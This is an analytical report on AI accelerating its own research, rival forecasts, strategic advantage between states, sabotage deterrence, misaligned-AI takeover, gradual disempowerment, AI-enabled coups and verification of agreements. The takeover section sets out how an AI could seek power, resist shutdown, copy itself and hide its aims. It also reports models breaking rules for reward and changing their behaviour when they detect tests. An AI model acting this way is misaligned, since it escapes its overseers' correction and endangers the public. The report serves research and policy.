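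Some research tasks may resist automation and so limit how much total research can grow. In Tadepalli's model, if AI does half of all research tasks in unlimited quantities, total research can grow at most sixfold, and if it does 90%, the ceiling is about 370 times. These figures assume that tasks can replace one another moderately well (σ = 0.61). With the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy, the ceilings are much lower. Because the ceiling rises as AI does more of the tasks, hard tasks need not prevent an explosion if AI keeps taking them over quickly enough. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has good data on which tasks will resist automation.

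Physical limits seem too distant to prevent the early stages of this acceleration. Forethought estimates that AI software could become about a trillion times more efficient before reaching them, which is about 40 doublings. It assumes that training the first AI as good as the best humans will take about 100,000 times as much computation as a human brain uses to learn, and that software could improve a further ten millionfold after closing that gap. With *r* = 1.2, progress would become ten times faster after only 20 doublings. The estimate is very uncertain, though, and returns would probably fall well before software reached the limit.

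### Evidence from inside the laboratories

The clearest change in how AI companies do research is that AI now writes much of their code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May, and that the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic acknowledges that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

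Kwa estimates what an eightfold increase in code might mean for research. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helped with nothing else, their total output would rise by a factor of the square root of eight, or 2.8. Because computing power is scarce, AI progress would speed up only 1.8 times. If AI also writes almost twice as many lines as a person would for the same job, researchers' output doubles and progress speeds up about 1.5 times. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic reached a similar conclusion in its August risk report, saying that its research was significantly faster but had not doubled in speed. The company had become less confident of this because its newest models were getting close to full marks on its tests.

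Anthropic's staff report a bigger difference, with the median respondent in a March poll of 130 research employees estimating that they produced about four times as much with AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* casts doubt on that figure and on Anthropic's view that overall progress would double only with an uplift ten times larger than the one it had observed. The post's guess is that a fivefold gain in labour would be enough to double progress. On the formula Kwa uses, a fortyfold gain would make progress more than seven times faster.

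Models do best at research with a fixed goal. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks for a faster version. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code run about three times faster on average, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it run 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Models' judgement is improving too, but from a lower base. Anthropic's researchers looked at 129 moments when a colleague had taken a wrong turn, and asked models what they would have done next. The best model's suggestion was better than the person's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026. The test covered only wrong turns, so models might do worse where the person was right.

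By August, Claude was "leading" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work on its own in any area Anthropic measured.

OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this figure measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

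Google DeepMind looked for a speed-up in October and found no significant one. Its report on the Gemini 4 Argon model drew on a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists, according to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. AI wrote more than 75% of the company's working code, but people still had to edit about 88% of code changes. An internal index of 92 tests had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before, but this 30% increase in speed was not statistically significant. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and computing power.

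Six weeks later the laboratory's new chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited recursive self-improvement with speeding up its recent model development, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026). Both statements may be true, since a 30% speed-up could easily go undetected in a few months of data, and Google released more models after Argon. But Kavukcuoglu was explaining in an interview how Google had caught up with its rivals, and he published no measurement. The October report is better evidence. Together with Anthropic's figures, it suggests that by the autumn of 2026 AI had sped up AI research by a little under twofold at most, and possibly by too little to measure.

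### AI 2027 and rival forecasts

The best-known forecast of an intelligence explosion is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It follows a fictional company whose AI assistants make its algorithmic progress 50% faster in early 2026 and three times faster by January 2027. In March 2027 the company develops a "superhuman coder", which matches the best engineers at any coding task and works faster and more cheaply, and by the end of the year it has superintelligence.

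The scenario's early milestones look fairly accurate. Kwa estimates that Anthropic was working at 1.5 to 1.8 times normal speed in mid-2026, close to the scenario's figure for early 2026, although Google DeepMind's results fall short of it. The later milestones look too early. In October, OpenAI's agents working alone finished 35% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks. The scenario's superhuman coder, due five months later, would finish nearly all of the coding tasks among them. When the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025, it found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the events the scenario places in December 2027 would happen around the middle of 2029.

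In December 2025 the project also released a new model that forecast the full automation of coding about three years later than the old one had, mostly because the forecasters now expected partial automation to speed up research less. In spring 2026 they moved their dates earlier again as coding agents improved. The forecasters are at least responding to evidence, but their dates deserve wide margins because they moved later and then earlier within a few months.

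Other forecasters disagree just as much. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used to think superintelligence was most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he instead expects AI to equal the best human AI researchers in about two years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because of how fast AI advanced in mathematics. In a debate that Patel published two weeks later, Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the chess estimate of *r*, put the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces better-than-expert AI before 2029 at about 20%, and gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, calculates that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger even to sustain itself.

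Mathematics is good evidence for part of Patel's forecast, because some AI research is as easy to check as a proof. A program can measure, for example, whether a new algorithm trains a small model faster. Other results appear only when a company trains a full-size model, which is expensive and takes months. AI could therefore soon do most of the first kind of research while people still decide which ideas to test at full size. If the full-size tests limit the speed of progress, Erdil's dates are more plausible. But even this sceptical forecast gives a 20% chance within about two years, which is very high for an event of this size and a reason for governments to prepare.

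### Other sciences

If AI transforms its own field first, the next question is how quickly other research follows. In the survey *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu and colleagues, September 2026), by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, 637 American and British scientists reported that AI saved them an average of almost seven hours a week, about 15% of a 45-hour week. About 41% had a longer backlog of untested hypotheses than before, while about 25% had a shorter one. Codreanu and colleagues infer that the bottleneck is moving to testing and checking.

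The scientists estimated their own time savings, and Google sells AI tools to scientists, so the seven-hour figure may be too high. The backlog is more convincing because it is unflattering to Google and is what we would expect if weak links limit research. Suppose a biologist spends half of each project reading, planning and analyzing, and the other half growing cells. AI that did the first half instantly would only double the biologist's speed. It would also produce more ideas than the laboratory could test.

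The sciences that need the least physical work to check ideas would then change first. Mathematics and computer science have already changed greatly. Chip design can use simulation for much of its work but eventually needs a factory. Biology and materials science need laboratories at nearly every step, and medicine also needs trials with patients who take months or years to recover or fall ill. Chan and colleagues note that training AI may also be slower in these fields because feedback comes late. An intelligence explosion would not directly remove these delays, but better models might choose experiments so well that scientists need fewer.

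### Robots that build robots

The chip production loop could be part of a larger industrial explosion, in which machines do all the physical work of making more machines, so human labour no longer limits output. The speed of growth would depend on how long machines take to make new machines worth as much as themselves, and on how much of their output goes into making more machines.

On Jones and Tonetti's assumptions, a fully automated economy that invested 20% of its output would grow by only 3% a year and double in 23 years. If it invested half, it would grow by 15% a year and double in five years. If it invested everything, it would grow by 35% a year and double in a little over two years. A fully automated economy would therefore grow explosively only if its owners built machines instead of consuming most of the output, as a government preparing for war might.

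In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Hadshar estimate that robot factories using present-day physical technology could reproduce themselves about once a year if AI did all the thinking. Better machines would shorten this time. The estimate is speculative, since no factory today comes close to reproducing itself without people.

The slowest essential part limits the whole loop. Robots need chips, and a chip factory takes years to build, so robot numbers could grow quickly only until the existing factories reached full capacity. Robots might build factories faster than people do by working around the clock, but concrete still has to set and engineers still have to calibrate the equipment. Mines and power stations pose similar problems. Forethought argues that innovation has more than made up for scarce raw materials in the past. It estimates that energy on Earth would allow about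 100,000 times as much chip production. That is about 17 doublings, which would take 17 years at one doubling a year and 34 years at one every two years.

Ordinary progress in robotics could cause an industrial explosion without an intelligence explosion, though it would come later. Its new mines and power stations would be visible from space. A software explosion could bring it forward by solving the control problems that make robots clumsy. Even then, the first few million robots would have to be built in ordinary factories, so the industrial explosion would come years after the software explosion unless carmakers and similar companies converted their plants as quickly as they would in wartime.

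### Who can see inside the laboratories

An intelligence explosion driven by software would need no new buildings and would start out of public view, in a few companies that use their newest models internally before releasing them. Outsiders mostly rely on what these companies choose to measure. OpenAI counts agent-workdays, Anthropic grades its tasks by level of automation, and Google DeepMind combined a small survey with its own index. Because the measures differ, nobody can use them to tell which company is closest to automating its research.

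Companies also have reasons to describe themselves differently to investors, who like to hear that a company is close to recursive self-improvement, and to regulators, who do not. In the week that Google DeepMind's safety report found no significant acceleration, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said Gemini models were already helping to create their successors.

Outside assessors can help only as far as their contracts allow. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually deep access to the company. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely and disclose that Anthropic had removed material. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to protect information that could help other AI developers. Much of that evidence was open to several interpretations. The public therefore could not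 check METR's conclusions on a question about which both METR and Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much research AI does, how well people oversee the agents and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several organisations a permanent place inside the company. OpenAI thinks the law should require companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Until such a law exists, a company can stop publishing its figures whenever they become awkward.

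According to Chan and colleagues, current reporting rules either do not adequately cover AI that companies use for their own research or do not specify what companies must report. Tadepalli's calculations suggest that a new rule should begin with the rate of efficiency progress. Knowing the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion is possible, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24%. A company could report that rate without revealing the methods behind it, so the usual reason for secrecy is weaker here than for much of METR's evidence. It could give a government body more sensitive details in confidence, such as how it divides its chips between experiments and AI researchers.

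Regulators would also have to decide how often companies must report. A yearly report would be enough at today's pace, but at ten times that pace it would cover what now takes ten years. A rule could require monthly figures once a company's research ran at twice its normal speed, a threshold Anthropic already uses in its risk reports.

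## Superhuman AI: one-sided advantage and loss of human control

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 suggests that AI already surpasses most people, and perhaps everyone, in parts of mathematics. Superintelligence would be a much larger change because it would surpass people in all areas. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that a superintelligent system might be as far ahead of people as people are ahead of frogs or field mice.

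A government with sole access to an AI that was superhuman only at mathematics would gain new theorems and perhaps the ability to break some of its rivals' codes. It would still need people to design its weapons, plan its budget and negotiate with its allies, and they would work little faster than before. A superintelligent system would do all of those jobs better than people do. Most bottlenecks in cognitive work would disappear at once, although physical ones would remain.

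Mathematics also has a safeguard that most work lacks. A proof checker can confirm that a proof is right even if nobody understands it, so people can safely rely on a mathematician far better than themselves. No program can do this for a war plan or a banking reform, so officials who took such advice from a superintelligent system would have to trust it, and they could not take over the work if it failed.

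### The case for a decisive strategic advantage

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one actor to overpower all others. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described it in 2014 as a lead sufficient for "complete world domination", a definition that Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) adopts. The argument that AI could provide one has four premises:

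1. Developers can build AI that far exceeds people in nearly all cognitive work.
2. The leader pulls ahead faster than others can copy it.
3. The leader turns its lead into usable power before rivals can react.
4. The leader uses that power and manages to keep it.

Someone who gave each premise a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, should give the conclusion only 24%.

The best reason to doubt that developers can build such systems is that current ones surpass people mainly where a program can check their work. The training that produced superhuman mathematicians may therefore not produce superhuman strategists. The political scientist James Fearon goes further in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He doubts that anyone can usefully define superintelligence and prefers to ask what it could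 not do. For example, it could not predict the direction of an attack if a general had chosen it by tossing a coin in private. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. Viruses, for example, were hard to imagine before modern medicine.

The argument that the leader pulls ahead depends on how fast AI improves. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks a lead of "mere months" could be decisive during a rapid intelligence explosion, because a few months could then bring as much progress as years do at today's pace.

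Forethought describes an economic version, in which one country outgrows the others without attacking anyone. When countries all grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes stay the same. If machines did all the work, larger economies might grow faster than smaller ones, and output could follow

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where *Y*₀ is starting output, *t* is time and *k* sets the speed. Suppose two trading blocs start with outputs of 60 and 40, and the larger one initially grows by 30% a year, so *k* is 0.005. After three years their outputs are 600 and 100, and the larger bloc's share has risen from 60% to 86%. A country that starts with less than half of world output cannot do this alone, because the others could trade among themselves and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter, but Forethought thinks a lead in AI could take it to about 70%, by analogy with Britain's rise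 during the industrial revolution.

The strongest objection to the idea that a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world is that its rivals can steal or copy discoveries the leader has to make itself. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, for example, built on training techniques from American companies. Rivals can also train their models on the answers that a company sells to its customers, and take apart any chip or robot they can buy. To stop this, the American government would have to block profitable sales by its own companies. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the world only if it made a large, coordinated effort to prevent copying.

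A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replies that spies work at human speed, so they could not keep up with a country progressing a hundred times faster than normal. This is a good point about know-how that leaks slowly, but a weaker one about the theft of a model's parameters, which would give the thief all the progress in that model at once. The thief would still need enough chips to run the model on a similar scale.

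A lead could also last without an intelligence explosion. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report, models a leader that has both better AI and wider deployment. Both gaps shrink as rivals catch up, at yearly rates *a* and *b*. But deployment teaches the leader how to improve its AI, with strength *β*, and better AI encourages more deployment, with strength *ρ*. When hardware is plentiful, the lead grows if

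β × ρ > a × b

If each gap would otherwise shrink by 20% a year, *a* × *b* is 0.04. Feedbacks of only 0.3 each would then make the lead grow, because their product, 0.09, is larger than 0.04.

The leader's advantage faded in only 20% to 24% of Sytsma's simulations, depending mainly on the length of its head start and how fast capital moved. In 39% to 62% of them, the leader's income was at least 100 times its rival's after twenty years. Sytsma drew *β* and *ρ* evenly from the range 0 to 1 because nobody has measured either, so these percentages are not probabilities of real events. If both gaps shrink at 20% a year, values drawn this way make the lead grow 83% of the time, so much of the result comes from the choice of range. Measuring how much deployment improves AI would be more informative than running more simulations.

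### Factories and nuclear weapons

A country that leads in AI would have new weapon designs before it had the weapons. Fearon points out that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories, and that armed forces then have to make thousands of decisions before they can use it. People disagree about such decisions, and rivals would have time to notice the new factories. A cyberweapon needs no factory, so hacking is the most likely way for a country to turn its lead into power within weeks.

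The strongest military claims concern nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, distinguishes two levels of military advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its rivals but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. It might remove that threat, and so gain a "strategic monopoly", by finding every submarine and mobile launcher or by building a missile defence that nothing could get through.

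Fearon considers this second level unlikely. An attacker would have to destroy submarines, launchers and bombers almost simultaneously, in an operation it could never rehearse. If the rival had 300 weapons and the attacker had an independent 99.9% chance of destroying each, there would still be a 26% chance that at least one survived, and the attacker could not confirm that 99.9% was the right figure. Rivals could also add decoys, hide submarines in their own lakes or smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities in advance. North Korea is poor and small, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade.

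This is a strong argument against the conquest of a nuclear power. But most countries have no nuclear weapons, and a nuclear power could avoid invasion and still become economically irrelevant. Fearon also concedes having no good answer to AI that could brainwash or extort a country's leaders. A superintelligent system might therefore let one state dominate much of the world without giving it a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense.

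A state with such an advantage might not use it. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union, even though the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive strikes. Forethought adds that a bloc that outgrew everyone else would set a dangerous precedent for its own members. Of 100 people with equal wealth, 51 could outgrow the other 49, and then 26 of the 51 could outgrow the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the 51. A dictator who controlled the whole leading country would have less to fear from such a split, and AI surveillance could help them keep power.

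Rivals could sabotage the leader's project before it is finished, rather than wait to find out what kind of leader they face. This possibility makes the period before superintelligence dangerous in itself.

### Conflict over AI that does not yet exist

In March 2025 Jim Mitre of RAND told a US Senate subcommittee that AGI, by which he meant human-level or superhuman intelligence across a wide variety of cognitive tasks, would create five problems for national security. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, lists them as follows:

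| Problem | What could happen |
|---|---|
| Wonder weapons | One state suddenly gains a decisive weapon, such as a cyberattack that prevents any cyberattack in reply |
| Systemic shifts | The balance of power changes as armed forces adopt AGI on a large scale |
| Empowered nonexperts | AI guides untrained people through the steps of making dangerous weapons |
| Artificial entities | AI acts independently and may resist people who try to switch it off |
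| Instability | Fear of a rival's progress leads to an arms race or a pre-emptive attack |

Fearon thinks the first two are too unlikely to justify an arms race and would give more attention to nonexperts with weapons of mass destruction. But instability requires only that leaders believe a rival is about to build AGI, even if no one does.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses game theory to explain why such a belief could be more dangerous than nuclear rivalry. In a nuclear standoff, a state gains from striking first only if the prize is worth more than

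V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

where *I* is the cost of attacking, *π* is the chance that the strike disarms the rival and *D* is the damage from retaliation. If *I* is 10, *D* is 1,000 and *π* is one half, the prize must be worth more than 1,020. Waiting is the better choice for almost any prize, because a state that waits survives. In the model of an AGI race, a state that waits is not safe. If its rival succeeds, the rival dominates it, and if the rival loses control of its AI, both suffer the catastrophe.

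The model assumes that AGI brings total domination, which Fearon disputes. But leaders who believed the assumption would have the same reason to race even if it were false. The philosopher Petr Jedlička compares this kind of effect to a bank run, in which customers who wrongly expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and make it fail. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) uses the term "social singularity" for the upheaval that people's expectation of superhuman AI could cause before the AI arrives.

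Governments already act on some of these expectations. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) describes a policy of building "American AI dominance". *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) warned that states might be tempted to attack data centres, since this alone could do substantial harm. Iran has since targeted data centres with drones, according to *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026). This shows that a state at war may treat computing infrastructure as a target, though it is not a sign that Iran feared superintelligence.

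Researchers disagree about whether a faster race would be safer. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks the main danger is a long period in which states cannot tell how advanced their rivals' AI is, and that a quick, open race could shorten that period. The policy researcher Miles Brundage thinks the danger is speed itself, because companies and countries cut corners on safety to stay ahead. Kreps's argument works only if the race is open, but states that expect a military advantage from AI have good reason to hide their progress.

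A preventive war over AI still looks unlikely in the near future. Rendall and colleagues note that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that the two leading countries, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. They think the risk would rise sharply if one side could see that its rival's AI was undergoing an intelligence explosion. Taiwan adds to the risk because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it.

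### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep the peace through the threat of sabotage, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that tried to gain a monopoly on superintelligence would expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeded. The rivals would have reason to do this whether or not they thought the project was safe, because a state that kept control of its AI could dominate them and one that lost control could endanger everyone.

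Rivals could interfere in increasingly dangerous ways. They could begin by spying, then have hackers or insiders secretly sabotage a training run. If that failed, they could openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, and finally fire missiles at it. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the target could not easily protect itself, because an underground data centre takes three to five times as long to build and rivals could sabotage it during construction. To make the standoff safer, the paper recommends agreeing on what each step means, building data centres far from cities, and allowing inspections so that nobody bombs a data centre that only answers customers' questions.

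The analogy with nuclear deterrence is weakest on the question of when a state must act. A nuclear state retaliates after a visible attack, while a state that relied on sabotage would have to act before the danger was visible, guessing what a rival's software might become. An intelligence explosion driven by software would make this guess especially hard, because it could begin in existing buildings.

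Critics also doubt that the threats would work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would be left, and relying on it would be dangerously unstable. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China starting a war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. Covert sabotage avoids that risk, but Karl Mueller notes in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that the victim may not know whom to punish.

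Training runs often go wrong for no obvious reason, which Hendrycks and colleagues see as an advantage because it makes sabotage easier to hide. But a company whose training run failed by accident might also blame a foreign government. The threat of sabotage is probably enough to make a rival more cautious and could delay a project. It is a poor basis for lasting stability, because the safest forms of sabotage may fail and the most effective ones could start a war.

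### Takeover by misaligned AI

A race between states could also end with no state in control. An AI system is *misaligned* if it pursues goals other than the ones people meant to give it. The argument that such a system could take power from people has five steps:

1. Developers will build systems that plan and act on their own over long periods, because such systems are useful.
2. Training may give a system the wrong goals. It rewards what a system does, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour.
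3. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without interruption, so a system with the wrong goals has a reason to gain power and avoid being switched off.
4. A system far more capable than people could succeed, for example by copying itself to other computers, breaking into critical systems or persuading people to help.
5. People would not stop it in time, because it would have a reason to behave well until they no longer could.

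The argument does not require the system to be conscious or to hate anyone. The physicist Stephen Hawking compared such a system to an engineer who has nothing against ants but floods an anthill to build a hydroelectric dam.

Evidence from 2026 supports two of these steps. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, and Rendall and colleagues cite the investigations as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules to obtain a reward. This supports the claim that training can produce behaviour developers do not want. Rendall and colleagues also report that the most advanced models can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behaviour. This makes developers less likely to notice a problem in time.

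Neither finding shows that a model has a lasting aim of gaining power, since a model that breaks a rule to finish a task may have no aims once the task is over. But the second and third steps together require a wrong goal that persists across many tasks and that extra power would serve. Other AI systems could also help people catch a misaligned one, although copies of the same model might share the same fault.

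Experts remain divided. Rendall and colleagues report that in a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 40% of researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043. That year Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence and concluded that it was hard to be extremely confident either that misaligned AI posed a large existential risk or that it posed none. Hendrycks and colleagues think people would probably lose control of AI if they started fully automated AI research at full speed with current safeguards.

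Hendrycks and colleagues also fear that officials in an AI race might accept a more than 10% risk of losing control if the alternative were to fall behind a rival. By comparison, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set a limit of three in a million on the chance that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control without a takeover or a superintelligent system. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. A government that relies on taxes from work has a reason to keep its workers educated and healthy. It also needs soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders. Companies need employees and customers with wages to spend. The paper suggests that this dependence may matter even more than deliberate forms of control such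 as voting and boycotts.

If AI did most of this work, that reason to serve people would weaken. Competition would push institutions to rely on AI, since a company that waited for human approval would lose business to one that did not, and armies would face similar pressure. The companies that gained could spend their profits lobbying for laws that favoured them. AI could also produce most of the news and entertainment that shape people's opinions, which would make it harder for people to organise. Elections might continue while officials relied on AI to draft, interpret and carry out laws that few people understood.

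Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more severe outcome. In the milder one, people are richer than today but have little say in what happens. In the more severe one, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet basic needs while the economy grows quickly.

Retired people are a good test of this argument. Most no longer work or serve in the army, yet rich democracies spend heavily on their pensions and health care. Their votes protect them, and retirement may even increase their influence by giving them a shared interest and time for politics. People can therefore keep considerable power after the economy stops depending on their work.

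But retired people have allies who still work. Younger voters have parents to support and expect to draw pensions themselves, and many people think that pensioners earned their income over a working life. The state also needs the officials, judges and police officers who make votes count. The example shows that votes can protect a group that does not work, but not that they would protect a population in which hardly anyone works.

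Oil states come closer to that situation, because their governments depend less on taxing their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such "rentier states" can ignore their people more easily and use oil money to keep elites and the army loyal. Saudi Arabia fits this description, since it gives its citizens many benefits but little say in government. Norway does not, since it was already a democracy with strong institutions when it discovered oil and has remained one. Researchers still dispute how much oil harms democracy in general.

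The contrast suggests that a country may have a better chance of turning out like Norway if it has strong courts, elections and public ownership before AI income arrives. But both countries in the comparison still need people to run their ministries and armies. No existing state shows what happens when a government needs neither its people's taxes nor their service.

Jedlička objects that the theory leaves out resistance. Kulveit and colleagues describe a society that slides towards disaster with little opposition, but people have often organised against new technologies or changed how societies used them. Opposition could slow the process, reverse it in some countries or turn it into open conflict. This is a convincing objection to the idea of a smooth decline, though Kulveit and colleagues already argue that losses in one area weaken resistance in others, as when companies use their profits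 to influence politics.

Resistance may also come too late. Workers can win a strike only while employers need them. In the growth models of Jones and Tonetti, wages can rise until shortly before machines take over the last tasks. Workers might therefore have little reason to resist while they still had the power to, and lose that power by the time their wages fell.

### Seizure of power by a small group

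A small group could use the same loss of dependence to take power deliberately. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). In Fearon's summary of their argument, the head of an AI project, a head of state or a military official could create an AI workforce loyal to one person. That loyalty might be hard to detect, and the workforce might control robots and drones.

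Coups and dictatorships normally need soldiers to obey and officials to keep the government working, and some of them may refuse or warn others. Kulveit and colleagues count this power to refuse among the main limits on governments. A leader whose AI systems could do those jobs would need far fewer accomplices. Forethought adds that the leader and these accomplices could use obedient AI to run the government and the economy, and could then block the trade and copying that would otherwise help other countries catch up.

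A coup using AI soldiers and officials could happen before any AI system surpassed people in every area, because the soldiers and officials would only have to be competent, numerous and obedient. But someone would first have to give AI enough control over weapons and administration. Slow military procurement currently slows this, and a state that bought its AI systems from several suppliers would be harder to capture through any one of them.

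One solution to AI takeover would make this danger worse. A system that always did what its owner wanted would never seize power for itself, but it would readily help an owner who wanted to seize power. To guard against both dangers, an AI system would have to accept correction from legitimate authorities but refuse to help any of them break the constitution. Someone would then have to decide which authorities were legitimate, and a government planning a coup would claim to be one of them.

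### Who may build it, who commands it and what states can verify

Governments could let anyone build superintelligent systems, restrict the work to a few licensed companies, run a national project or share an international one. Fewer projects would be easier to supervise, but each would give more power to whoever controlled it. Hendrycks and colleagues oppose an American project to win a monopoly on superintelligence, arguing that satellites could easily find it and China would not wait for it to succeed. An international project might cause less alarm, though its members would have to trust one another with the results.

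A rule about who may build superintelligent systems also needs to define what it covers. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that the researchers interviewed disagreed about whether "red lines" for automated research would work. One said that more concrete red lines have less to do with the danger people worry about. For example, a limit on computing power is easy to check, but a more efficient method could produce a dangerous system without exceeding it. A limit on what systems can do would address the danger more directly but be harder to test, particularly if models behave differently during tests.

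Who commands an AI system is a separate question from who owns it. Fearon remarks that if AI gave its owner godlike powers, nobody could build institutions strong enough for people to trust even their own government with it. For less powerful systems, a law could require several people from different institutions to approve any change to a system's basic instructions, and independent inspectors could check for hidden loyalties. The AI that audits a government's systems should come from a different developer, so that one person could not corrupt both. Contracts would be a weak substitute for such a law, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed.

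States would also need to check that others were keeping their agreements, including any to slow development. Brundage suggests *compute accounting*, in which a country explains what its advanced chips are doing until the unexplained share, or "dark compute", is acceptably small. This is possible because a chip can do only a limited number of calculations per second and a few companies make the most advanced chips.

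The share of chips that can safely go unaccounted for depends on how much computing a dangerous project needs. Suppose training a forbidden system takes 100,000 chips for three months, and a country cannot account for 50,000 of its million chips. Those 50,000 chips could train the system in six months. If better software doubled training efficiency every 4.5 months, as Chan and colleagues estimate it now does, then nine months later the same chips could do it in six weeks. An agreement based on computing power would therefore have to tighten its limits regularly, and more often if AI research sped up.

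Tracking chips also doesn't show how they are used, because the same data centre can serve customers or run AI researchers. Hendrycks and colleagues propose AI inspectors that would examine code on site and report only whether the facility was following the rules, so that no foreign official would see company or military secrets. The inspected state would have to be sure that the inspector was not a spy, and the other side that nobody had tampered with it. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same volume as Fearon, make the more modest proposal that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI visibly different from civilian AI, for instance through separate hardware.

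A cartel of this kind would help states recognise each other's weapons, but a civilian laboratory could still build a superintelligent system. Checking for that would require something closer to compute accounting, and governments would also need a plan in case the checks failed. Mitre recommends preparing for a loss of control and for a surprise Chinese lead. Brundage points out that past arms-control agreements took years of research and negotiation, so work on verification would have to start long before states agreed on what to forbid.

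## Whether the order matters and whether it can be changed

Developing ways to verify arms agreements and retraining office workers as electricians both take years. The first is useful mainly if states later decide to limit superhuman AI, and the second mainly if AI removes many office jobs. A government that cannot prepare fully for both would want to know which situation will come first. In Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Oliver Sourbut argue that this question is at least as useful for planning as the question of when AGI will arrive, and that researchers have given it much less attention.

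Their argument has three premises:

1. AI could transform several different things before AGI arrives, including the economy, science, military power and the way people work out what to believe.
2. Early changes affect who has power, which tools exist and how people think about AI, so they change which preparations for later stages will work.
3. People today have more influence over the early changes than over the later ones.

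If these claims hold, much of the best work people can do now is to find out what AI will change early and help that change go well. Vaintrob and colleagues are more confident that the order matters than they are about what it is.

### Three paths

On the "silent intelligence explosion" path, AI has modest effects until a breakthrough sets off the feedback loop in AI research, and a world much like today's suddenly faces superintelligent systems. On the "turbocharged economy" path, AI takes on larger and larger tasks and drives growth in many industries. Many people lose their jobs, research speeds up but still needs people, and society learns by trial and error to handle AI agents before the intelligence explosion begins. On the "epistemics first" path, where "epistemics" refers to matters of knowledge, AI becomes part of how people find information, make decisions and reach agreements,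 working in the background much as search engines do now.

| Path | What to prepare |
|---|---|
| Silent intelligence explosion | Ways to automate safety research, and plans for a coordinated slowdown at the critical time |
| Turbocharged economy | Laws and technical rules for AI agents, checks on concentrated power, and plans in case governments cannot keep up with companies |
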